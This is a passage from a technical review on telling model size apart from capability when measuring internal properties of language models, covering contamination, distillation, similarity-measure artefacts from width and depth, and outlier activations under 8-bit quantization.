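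Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and to versions of it fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the original papers, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. When every model received the same preparation, that lead nearly vanished. The method was also more stable than supervised training. Changing the single example moved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test by less than 1 point, while choosing a different set of 1,000 examples for supervised training moved it by over 16.

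Part of the 27 points may come from differences in test conditions, because Wang and Heckel took the "before" scores from other papers and measured the "after" scores themselves. One fine-tuned Llama model fell from 50.0% to 46.3% after the extra training, which suggests that the conditions differed. Its base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, but the 0.6% probably didn't reflect the model's real ability.

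The method doesn't suit coding tasks, where two correct programs may look so different that a majority vote means little. It can also reward a shared mistake. When the researchers left out the single example on a set of medical cases, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers.

Both kinds of task training change the weights, so they might also change the property. A researcher can train copies of the models, use the copies to check whether the models match in capability, and measure the property in the originals. Measuring it in the copies as well would show whether task training affects it.

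### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions, or close variants of them, are in the training text. It raises a model's score without a matching rise in ability. A newer model has had more opportunity for contamination, because copies of a benchmark spread across the web after the benchmark is released. If contamination affects the new small model more, it biases the comparison towards the conclusion that the property follows size. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, mention a public index with 375 entries on benchmarks and models.

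Outsiders can seldom check whether a model was trained on the test questions. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on detection. The most direct method is to search the training text for the questions, but developers had not disclosed the training data for any of the ten leading models the team looked at in October 2024. Searching for matching word sequences also misses questions that a model has rephrased. Other methods look for signs in the model's behaviour, such as an unusually high probability for the exact wording of a question. Fu and colleagues tested three of the assumptions behind these methods and found that methods relying on them could do about as badly as random guessing.

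Contamination probably explains less of the newer models' advantage than format does. A model that had memorised the answers to ARC-Challenge should do well with or without a list of options, but the newer models scored higher only with the list. In the Apple study, removing documents that overlapped with the test questions changed the average by 0.2 points. It would still be safest to match the models using new questions written after both finished training.

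### Distillation

In distillation, a small model, called the student, learns from the output probabilities of a larger one, called the teacher. These probabilities indicate which other words would have been plausible at each point in a text, information the student might otherwise need many documents to learn. Some methods also train the student to copy the teacher's hidden states, so a property the two models share may be a direct result of that training.

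Parameter count (N) and training token count (D) don't reveal a model's data quality or training recipe. Rogers and Luccioni describe TinyBERT, a model with 4.4 million parameters that was distilled from BERT and learned from the same 3.3 billion tokens. That is 750 tokens per parameter, so judged by N and D alone, it could be mistaken for an ordinary overtrained model.

Evidence from one family of models suggests that distillation can give a student real ability, not just familiarity with a test. Among the fine-tuned models that Wang and Heckel examined, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent advantage after every model had received the same preparation.

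If a distilled small model has the property, a small network can hold it. But perhaps only a large network could have learned it from text, much as a person may follow a proof they would never have thought of. A distilled model therefore provides little evidence about whether small models develop the property by themselves. Counting the result as evidence that the property follows capability would underestimate the effect of size on learning.

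If the distilled model lacks the property, the property isn't necessary for the performance on which the pair matches. This is somewhat informative, because the student lacks the property even though it had a teacher to imitate. However, the student may have learned to copy the teacher's answers in a simpler way that wouldn't have worked without a teacher, so an ordinary small model with the same score might still have the property.

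Synthetic text can have a similar but weaker effect. When a large model rephrases documents or writes example answers, a small model trained on that text partly imitates the large one. A developer may still truthfully describe the small model as trained from scratch.

To separate inheritance from independent learning, a researcher could train two small models on the same human-written text, one with distillation from a teacher and one without. If both develop the property, it doesn't depend on the teacher. If only the distilled model does, the researcher could repeat the distillation with an equally capable teacher that lacks the property. If the new student also lacks it, the first student almost certainly inherited the property from its teacher.

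### Tokenizer, architecture and optimizer

Changing the tokenizer mainly affects measurement, since longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 nats on tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has a loss of 2.2 nats on tokens that average 4.6 bytes. The first model's loss is 0.72 bits per byte and the second's is 0.69, so the second predicts better despite its higher loss per token. Matching models on loss per token would therefore make the one with longer tokens look too weak. Measurements of the internal property may need a similar correction, because a model has one hidden state per token, and the tokenizer therefore affects how much weight each part of the text gets in an average over tokens. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing hidden states only where both tokenizers end a word.

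Architecture and optimizer settings can strengthen or weaken the property, as Ahmadian and colleagues showed for outlier activations. These effects may not show up in the scores, so matching capability more closely does not remove them. To rule them out, the researcher needs the early-stopped model or an old large model that shares the new recipe.

### Choosing models with fewer differences

When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for test questions, count repeats and look for instruction data or synthetic text, which removes much of the guesswork. OLMo-1B and Pythia-6.9B could make a useful pair. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list 2 trillion training tokens for OLMo-1B and 0.3 trillion for Pythia-6.9B, so both took about 1.2 × 10²² operations to train despite a sevenfold difference in size. (Hu and Frank give 3 trillion tokens for OLMo-1B, which would put its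 compute between those of Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B.) All the Pythia models score at the level of guessing on MMLU before task training, but afterwards they follow almost the same trend with compute as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. OLMo-1B and Pythia-6.9B may therefore match closely after the same task training, but this would need to be tested. Their training texts and tokenizers would still differ.

Comparing two models of the same size can show whether a change in data is enough to alter the property. OLMo-7B and OLMo-1.7-7B have the same number of parameters and similar token counts, but the developers added instruction data to the later model's pre-training. Size therefore can't explain any difference in the property between them.

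It is best to leave out distilled and pruned models, along with any whose developers don't say whether they used a teacher.

Early checkpoints from the small model's own training run share its tokenizer, architecture and main source of text, but they can differ in how well they handle test formats. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked one model's recall of facts through training. The model could complete factual sentences by 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions by 99,000, but it could verify statements only in a late stage that trained it on longer texts. A multiple-choice test may therefore miss facts that an early checkpoint can already recall. Developers also often save selected data for the end of training, so a checkpoint from before that stage was trained on a different mixture as well as less text.

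Training models of every size on one corpus, as the Pythia developers did, removes differences in text but doesn't make the text equally suitable for every size. In the Apple study's compute-optimal runs, keeping only the top 3% of tokens worked best at 10²⁰ operations, but the estimated best share at 10²³ operations was about 30%. Stricter filtering of a shared corpus would therefore favour smaller models over larger ones, and looser filtering the reverse. When the researchers trained models of a fixed size for longer, the best level of filtering changed much more slowly. Anyone training a new set of models could use two levels of filtering to test whether the difference between large and small models stays the same.

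## Similarity and geometry measures that change with width and depth

A measurement could differ between two identically trained models because one has longer hidden states or more layers. Some formulas give higher values for wider or deeper models even when the models have learned nothing. A property measured with such a formula will seem to follow size, even if the researcher carefully matches capability and data.

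The best-studied case is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that larger and more capable networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from text and others from images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić traced much of the evidence for it to the models' width and depth in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

### Scoring the similarity of two models

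To compare a language model with an image model, a researcher collects n captioned pictures and runs the captions through the language model and the pictures through the image model. This gives a table X with n rows and d_x columns for the language model and a table Y with n rows and d_y columns for the image model, where d_x and d_y are the widths of the two models. Each row of X represents one caption, and the same row of Y represents its picture. A similarity score s(X, Y) reduces the two tables to one number.

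A common score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. After subtracting the average from each column, its linear form is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix M. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the items in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. It is a global measure because it depends on distant pairs of items as well as close ones.

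Neighbour overlap is a local measure. For each item, the researcher lists the k closest other items in each model, then calculates the share that appears in both lists. The score is the average of these shares over all items. It does not measure exact distances.

### What unrelated models score

Suppose that X and Y are completely independent, and that each column has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the other columns of its table. The covariance between a column of X and a column of Y will then be close to zero but rarely exactly zero. Its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d_x · d_y pairs of columns, so the expected sum of squares, which Gröger and colleagues call the interaction energy, is:

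d_x · d_y / (n − 1)

For 1,024 items and widths of 768 and 4,096, this is 768 × 4,096 / 1,023, or about 3,075. The total is large because there are 3.1 million covariances, even though each is tiny.

The interaction energy is the numerator of CKA, apart from a constant factor that cancels. The denominator also grows with width, but too slowly to offset the numerator's growth. For independent numbers drawn from a normal distribution, the expected CKA is roughly √[d_x/(d_x + n) · d_y/(d_y + n)]. The table compares this value for n = 1,024 items with neighbour overlap for k = 10.

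| Widths | Interaction energy | Expected CKA | Expected neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 and 768 | 577 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 768 and 4,096 | 3,075 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 and 4,096 | 16,400 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 and 8,192 | 65,600 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Two unrelated models of width 4,096 would therefore seem very similar. Neighbour overlap avoids this because its baseline is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width. If the models are unrelated, each one's list of neighbours is a random choice of 10 items from the other 1,023, so about 1% of the entries will agree by chance. The researcher can also use the same k for every model, whereas each model's width is already fixed by its developer.

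The values in real hidden states are correlated, and some vary much more than others, so CKA behaves as if the model had fewer dimensions than it does. The true baseline is lower than in the table and depends on training as well as width.

Width also inflates CKA between models that are similar. If two representations have a true CKA, calculated from unlimited items, of 0.25, then with 1,024 items and the same bell-curve assumptions, the expected score is about 0.57 at a width of 768 and 0.85 at 4,096. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of items, the score in this setup approaches 1 as the width increases, whatever the true value. Using more items reduces the inflation, but lowering the baseline to 0.05 for two unrelated models of width 8,192 would take about 156,000 items.

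### Searching over layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer image model forms 384 pairs with a 32-layer language model and 960 with an 80-layer one. The highest of 960 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 384.

Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum score over M layer pairs exceeds the average by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where σ measures how much scores vary by chance. This bound grows slowly with M. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the maximum would be about 3.0 standard deviations above average for 384 pairs and 3.2 for 960. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of comparisons. Searching for the best pair therefore raises the score much more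 than going from 32 to 80 layers does. But deeper models are usually wider too, so their scores are often inflated even before the search.

### Correcting with shuffled pairs

The correction is a permutation test. The researcher shuffles which captions go with which pictures to see how high the score gets by chance, then compares the real score with that.

1. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers and record the highest, s.
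2. Shuffle the rows of the second model's tables, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Caption 5 might now go with picture 640.
3. Recalculate the similarity for every pair of layers and record the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, at least 200 times.
5. Sort the shuffled results together with the real one, and find the threshold τ, the value 95% of the way up. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st smallest of the 201 values.
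6. Calculate the corrected score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and replace it with zero if it is negative.

Shuffling breaks only the link between matching items and keeps each model's width, number of layers and internal arrangement of items. After correction, two unrelated models score above zero at most 5% of the time, and a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the shuffled scores would centre on 0.43 at a width of 768 and on 0.80 at 4,096. Using these averages as τ, the corrected score is about 0.25 at both widths. (The actual threshold is slightly higher than the average, so the result would be slightly lower.)

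The shuffled results should go through the same search as the real result. When Gröger and colleagues instead corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the highest score, unrelated models still scored higher the more layers they had.

### What remains of convergence

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the setting that Huh and colleagues used. They compared 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with image models from five families, making 204 pairs, on 1,024 pictures with text from Wikipedia. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability, meaning its rank at predicting text. The figures for Procrustes, which measures the mismatch left after rotating one representation onto the other, come from a subset with one family of image models.

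| Measure | Type | Correlation with capability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | local | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | local | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correction removes most of the trend in global similarity but hardly changes the trend in local similarity. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after correction, so items seem to have similar neighbours across models, but not similar distances to them. Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

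They say that corrected global CKA does not systematically increase with size, which seems a little too strong for a correlation of 0.45. With an existing unbiased version of CKA, the correlation is −0.01 when the shuffling is added and 0.65 without it. The global trend is clearly much weaker than it first appeared, but how much of it remains depends on the measure.

Gröger and colleagues give two caveats of their own. There is no true scale of similarity to check the scores against, so they report evidence for or against convergence rather than proof. The 5% guarantee assumes that the items are interchangeable. If the collection contains groups of related items, such as ten pictures of one bridge, the researcher has to restrict the shuffling to respect the groups.

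Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models with each other and found that they agree less about neighbours than about the overall layout. They ranked the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model and correlated the rankings between models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs, but only about 0.10 over the pairs in the smallest neighbourhoods. Part of this gap may arise because close pairs cover a narrow range of distances, which tends to lower a correlation. The low local agreement does not contradict the result from Gröger and colleagues, because they measured whether agreement increases with capability, and it can increase while still being low.

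Local convergence therefore remains after the correction, but it may follow either size or capability. The correction only adjusts for the effects of width and depth on the measurement, so it doesn't separate the two causes. In the LLaMA family, for example, the models rank in the same order by capability as by size. An overtrained small model could help separate them. If its neighbour overlap with the image models were as high as that of an older, larger language model with the same capability, a high overlap would not require a large model.

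### Does size reorganise reasoning?

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) claims that larger models reason better and also arrange their reasoning differently. Anderson compares Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as they write step-by-step answers to questions about law, science, code and mathematics. All measurements use the final layer.

The main measure is d₉₅, the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in a set of hidden states. For legal questions it fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, a drop Anderson calls crystallization. It stayed at 501 for mathematics, barely changed for science (237 to 235), and fell from 115 to 92 for code.

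Anderson calculated the overall d₉₅ from the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The result therefore describes how the models represent the questions, and isn't quite a measure of reasoning. It also isn't the width artefact in its simplest form, since the wider model has the lower d₉₅.

The value of 501 is also suspicious because it appears in three of the eight conditions. A second measure is the ratio of the overall d₉₅ to the typical d₉₅ within a single answer. Dividing the overall d₉₅ by this ratio gives a within-answer value of 51 in four conditions. These repeated values suggest that the calculation was capped at 500 and 50 directions somewhere, although Anderson doesn't mention any caps. If so, the true value for mathematics could have changed a lot between the models without changing the reported one.

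A limit would also undermine the claim that the larger model "untangles" legal reasoning, which depends on this ratio falling from 9.82 to 0.98. The numerator falls from 501 to 274, which accounts for less than a factor of two. The rest comes from the denominator, the value within answers, which rises from 51 to about 280, possibly only because the limit applied to one model and not the other. The paper's discussion also contradicts the 9.82 figure, giving the smaller model's ratio as about 1.1.

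Comparisons between subjects are distorted by the number of questions in each. A set of n points can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so code, with 164 questions to mathematics' 7,473, could not have scored above 163 however the models represent it. Code looks the most compact at least partly because it had the fewest questions.

Anderson also reports a value that doesn't depend on size. He measured the change in hidden state from each token to the next and calculated the cosine between successive changes, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. It was about −0.4 in every condition, which he interprets as a zig-zag built into the transformer. But a sequence of unrelated points gives about −0.5, because when one point lies far out in some direction, the step towards it and the step away from it are partly opposite. A value of −0.4 may show little more than that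 final-layer states differ a lot from one token to the next. Shuffling the order of the states within each answer would have tested this.

Anderson didn't separate size from training. The two models come from different releases, and he didn't report how accurately either answered the questions, so the difference on legal questions could follow capability rather than size. If Meta trained both on a similar amount of text, the smaller model was trained on about nine times as many tokens per parameter. He acknowledges that two sizes from one family can't show a sudden transition, that the datasets differ in more than subject, and that the results are correlations.

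### Is size a weak predictor of tree-like geometry?

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating size from training, because it also compares models of about the same size. It tests whether distances between hidden states resemble distances along a tree, as they might if models store hierarchies such as sentence structure.

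The measure takes four points at a time, splits them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, and adds the distances within the pairs for each split. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so half the difference between them, called δ, measures how far the points are from being tree-like. Yang and colleagues sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens from each prompt and layer and divided the result by the largest distance among the tokens, so that the size of the activations doesn't affect it.

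One study compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and also compared the mathematics-specialised versions at those two sizes. It then compared six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen families. The prompts came from sets of mathematics, coding, pronoun and truthfulness questions.

| Comparison | Difference in the final-layer median |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | −0.029 |
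| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | +0.035 |
| Lowest to highest of the six 7- and 8-billion-parameter models | 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model to coding version, on coding prompts | −0.238 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, middle to final layer, on mathematics prompts | −0.446 |

The change with size was small and went in opposite directions in the two Qwen series. It also varied by subject, with the larger base model less tree-like on mathematics and code but more tree-like on the other two sets. The difference between layers was more than ten times as large. Size can't explain the difference between the Qwen2.5-7B base model and its coding version, because they are the same size. General instruction tuning accounts for part of that difference, since the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 0.539 on coding prompts, between the base model's 0.676 and the coding version's 0.438.

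The published values can't be what the formula produces. For the corners of a square with sides of 1, the three sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is 0.41. Dividing by the diagonal, 1.41, gives 0.29, the maximum for any set of points in ordinary (Euclidean) space. Yet every final-layer median that Yang and colleagues report is above 0.4, and the middle layers of the base model are at about 0.995. Some definitions double the result, but that raises the limit only to 0.59. If all the values were too large by the same factor, the comparisons between them would still hold, but it is hard to be sure that they do without knowing the cause.

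Even if the comparisons hold, they show only that size had little effect between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in two related series. Yang and colleagues didn't match the models on capability, so size and capability could have had opposite effects on the measure that cancelled out. Comparing a larger model with a small one of equal capability could reveal this.

### Checking a measurement across sizes

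A researcher comparing an old large model with a new small one can catch most of these problems with a shuffled baseline, but what to shuffle depends on the measure. The researcher can shuffle the pairing of items for the similarity of two models, and the order of the states for steps through an answer. Neither shuffle affects d₉₅ or δ, which describe the shape of a single set of points. For these two measures, the researcher can shuffle each column of the table separately, which preserves the width and each column's variance but removes the correlations between columns. Both models also need the same number of items, preferably many more than the larger width.

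Correcting for the similarity found in shuffled pairs doesn't remove everything that models share without learning. Two captions that differ by one word will probably be neighbours in almost any network, because much of their input is the same. Shuffling the pairs destroys this shared structure too, so it would still count as similarity in a corrected comparison of two language models. Researchers can measure how much the input and architecture contribute by running the same texts through untrained models with the width, depth and tokenizer of each trained one, using several sets of random weights. If the untrained large and small models differ about as much as the trained ones, the difference doesn't require learning.

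In a simple test, Gröger and colleagues fed random numbers to pairs of unrelated, untrained networks. Uncorrected CKA rose with width, while the corrected score stayed at zero. Yang and colleagues mention an untrained control for one architecture and two sets of prompts, but give no figures for it. Subtracting an untrained model's score from a trained one's would be too simple a correction, because training changes how the variance is spread over the columns, and geometry keeps changing as training continues.

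Researchers should fix the rule for choosing a layer before they look at the results. In their main analyses, Wu and Khosla used the second-to-last layer of every model. Another option is to compare layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80, though these layers may not have the same function. Measuring at several relative depths would show whether the result depends on the depth chosen. If researchers have to search for the best layer, it is safer to choose it using half of the texts and measure the property on the other half.

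## Outlier activations, first credited to size

Outlier activations are enormous values in a few dimensions of a model's hidden state, and they make it hard to run the model with 8-bit numbers. Researchers first linked them to large model size, but later found that training choices strongly affect them.

### How one large value spoils 8-bit rounding

Developers usually run models with 16-bit numbers. Rounding those numbers to 8 bits, a form of quantization, halves the memory and can speed up the arithmetic. The simplest method, absmax rounding, divides the largest absolute value in a list by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every number to the nearest multiple of that step.

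If the largest value in a list is 3, the step is 0.024. Adding an outlier of 60 raises the step to 0.47, twenty times as coarse.

| Original value | Rounded without the outlier | Rounded with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0 |
| −0.70 | −0.71 | −0.47 |
| 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.83 |

The outlier keeps its exact value, but the small values lose much of their information. An outlier of 60 is realistic. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) found that values in ordinary dimensions usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5, while the main outlier in a 13-billion-parameter model had a median magnitude of 58.

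Most tokens in this study had outliers in the same dimensions, so giving each token its own step size would still leave most tokens with a coarse step. Dettmers and colleagues instead kept the outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits and rounded the rest to 8. With this method the 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.45 on web text, the same as without rounding, compared with 19.08 with absmax rounding.

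### The jump at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues looked for outliers in ten models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters. Four were OpenAI's GPT-2 models, five were Meta's, and one was GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens.

As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from about 65% to 100%, and the share of tokens with them rose from about 35% to 75%. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six dimensions. Simple 8-bit rounding began to fail at about the same size. The models also depended on the outliers. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while removing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%.

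The jump is between models from different developers, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and Meta's model with 6.7 billion. They differ in more than size, so the jump may not be a sudden effect of size. Meta's next smaller model has 2.7 billion parameters, so within Meta's series the change could have come gradually anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion.

Absmax rounding also raised the perplexity of Meta's small 125-million-parameter model, from 25.65 to 87.76, a far larger increase than in any of the bigger ones. Using finer step sizes and treating the outlier dimensions separately brought it back to 25.83, so outliers probably caused much of the increase.

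### Size or perplexity?

Dettmers and colleagues also compared outliers with perplexity, a measure of capability. The table gives their figures for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median magnitude of main outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 345 million | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| Meta | 125 million | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
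| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| Meta | 1.3 billion | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
| Meta | 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0 billion | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| Meta | 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| Meta | 13 billion | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

They concluded that perplexity, rather than size alone, determines when outliers spread through a model, mainly because the number of outlier dimensions rises "strictly" as perplexity falls but doesn't always rise with size. "Strictly" is too strong, since several models tie, but the number never falls as perplexity improves. The only exception to the trend with size is that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, has two outlier dimensions, while Meta's slightly smaller model has four. Capability could explain this exception, but a difference in training could explain it just as well.

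The first two models in the table are matched in capability, at least by perplexity, although one is almost three times the size of the other. They have the same number of outlier dimensions, which affect similar shares of layers and tokens, as expected if outliers follow capability. But the smaller model's main outlier is about three times as large as the larger model's. All five Meta models have larger outliers than any of the GPT-2 models, whose medians range from 6 to 9. So the number of outlier dimensions seems to correlate with capability, while their magnitude depends heavily on who trained the model.

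The perplexity match is also imperfect. Meta's training text included news and web pages from Common Crawl, the source of the test text, so the test may make Meta's models look more capable than they are.

### The same model with different training settings

Ahmadian and colleagues, a team at the company Cohere, tested training choices directly. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model from scratch many times, with the same architecture and data, and varied four settings:

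- Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step.
- Gradient clipping scales down unusually large updates to the weights.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's values during training.
- The 16-bit number format was either fp16 or bf16. The second covers a much wider range of magnitudes.

They then rounded the weights and activations to 8 bits and measured the average change in score over eight tasks.

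| Setting | First value | Change after rounding | Second value | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.1 | −0.09% | 0.001 | −1.36% |
| Gradient clipping | on | +0.41% | off | −1.36% |
| Dropout | 0 | +0.32% | 0.8 | −0.57% |
| Number format | bf16 | +0.77% | fp16 | −1.73% |

(The clipping runs used a weight decay of 0.001, and the format runs shown here used 0.01.)

Rounding shouldn't make a model better, so the gains of up to 0.77% suggest how much these averages vary by chance. Each figure also comes from a single run. The difference between 0.09% and 1.36% is not convincing by itself, but the other settings had effects of a similar size.

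Except for the run with a dropout of 0.8, all the models performed about equally well before rounding. Because these models had the same size, the same data and similar capability, differences in rounding damage among them must come from the training settings or from chance.

Some of the 6-billion-parameter models rounded badly even though none had an outlier dimension by Dettmers and colleagues' definition. With a lower threshold of 4.2, the run with fp16 and a weight decay of 0.01 had six outlier dimensions, affecting 68% of tokens, and the other runs had none. A threshold that adjusted to the spread of each token's values gave no clear pattern. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore relied on other measures, such as the average rounding error, which in one layer was 6.9 times as large with fp16 as with bf16.

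They then used the best settings to train models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their paper gives the largest model's average loss from rounding as 0.24% in one place and 0.26% in another, but its results section reports a gain of 0.08%, which fits the scores for individual tasks. All three figures are negligible compared with those for OPT-66B, a Meta model of similar size, which lost about 42% on three of the tasks.

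Large size alone therefore doesn't produce harmful outliers, but they might still require both a large model and an unfavourable training recipe. The team moved to 6 billion parameters because rounding did very little damage in its first experiments, at 410 million. The controlled runs are also weak evidence about overtrained models, because they were short, at about 39 billion tokens or 6.5 per parameter, and the damage grew as training went on.

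### Harmful outliers in a small model

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence from small models, which had 125 million parameters and the OPT design. Rounding to 8 bits raised perplexity from 16.0 to 63.4 with a standard architecture and optimizer, but only from 14.71 to 14.87 with a modified architecture and a different optimizer. Small models can therefore have harmful outliers, but they don't need them to perform well.

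Studies of overtrained models have mostly looked at massive activations, a related property that Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. These are individual values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, and they hardly change with the input, whereas the outliers in the 2022 study affect a whole dimension across most tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in two dimensions of the hidden state, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A value usually counts as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median, a criterion set out in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025).

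### Massive activations in overtrained models

Llama 3 8B is a useful test because Meta trained it on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, measured its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B, and found an activation of about −300 at the first token. So the overtrained model has massive activations, though smaller than those of the older and larger LLaMA2-13B, which reached −1,211.

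*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) instead reports a maximum of only 30 to 40 for Llama 3 8B. The two studies may have prepared their texts differently. According to *House of Cards* (2024), massive activations in the Llama 3 family occur at a special marker that normally opens a text. A researcher who omits this marker or ignores the first token could miss them. Anyone comparing models should therefore check how massive activations in each model depend on the opening token.

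In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 models. For five of the eight model families, the table compares the largest activation in a representative layer of the smallest and largest dense models they tested.

| Family | Smallest model | Largest activation | Largest model | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
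| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 7,968 | 32 billion | 22,144 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 14,208 | 32 billion | 35,328 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 billion | 122 | 27 billion | 167 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 2,992 | 27 billion | 157,696 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 245,760 | 27 billion | 696,320 |

The larger model has the higher value in every family, but most of these differences are small compared with those between families. The Qwen3 value rises 2.5-fold from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, while the value for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model is almost 1,500 times that for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Two families also break the trend at a middle size, 9 billion parameters, where Qwen3.5 reaches 956 and Gemma 2 falls to 1,656.

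Not all of these meet the strict definition of massive activations. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails because the median value at the same token is 13.9, so its largest value is only about 570 times the median. The smallest Qwen3.5 model fails because all its activations are small. Qwen2.5-1.5B could still be hard to round, which is why Chen and colleagues preferred to use the maximum alone.

Gemma 2 also shows that distillation doesn't automatically pass on a teacher's properties. The largest activations in the distilled 2- and 9-billion-parameter models are about 50 and 95 times smaller, respectively, than in their 27-billion-parameter teacher.

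Long training alone is not enough to produce outliers in a small model. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, describe work by Park and colleagues (2025), who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, about 700 per parameter, without the usual outliers. Park's group had replaced Adam, the standard optimizer, with one chosen to prevent outliers.

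### A comparison that would have misled

Newer models often lose little performance when rounded, despite having massive activations. Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, applied simple 8-bit rounding to OPT-6.7B, three Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Cohere's Command-R 35B. Outliers caused clear damage only in OPT-6.7B. Paglieri and colleagues suspect this is because OPT-6.7B was trained in fp16 and the others in bf16. That explanation fits Ahmadian and colleagues' results, but the comparison wasn't a controlled test of it.

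The rounding method probably helps too. Paglieri and colleagues gave each token its own step size, so a massive activation at the first token makes the rounding coarse only for that token, whereas an outlier dimension affects nearly every token. In Chen and colleagues' survey, rounding with one step size for everything tended to be worse when the maximum was larger. Whether a small model has "harmful outliers" therefore depends partly on how the researcher rounds.

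A three-model comparison based on rounding damage would probably have given the wrong answer. The three models could be OPT-66B (old and large), OPT-2.7B (old and small) and Llama 3 8B (new and small). Llama 3 8B is almost certainly as capable as OPT-66B, since it roughly matches Llama 2 70B. Rounding badly damages OPT-66B but does little harm to the other two, which is the pattern listed in the earlier table of predictions for a property that follows size. A change in training recipe is the better explanation, but this is clear only from the newer large models, Command-R 35B and the 52-billion-parameter Cohere model.

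### What causes outliers

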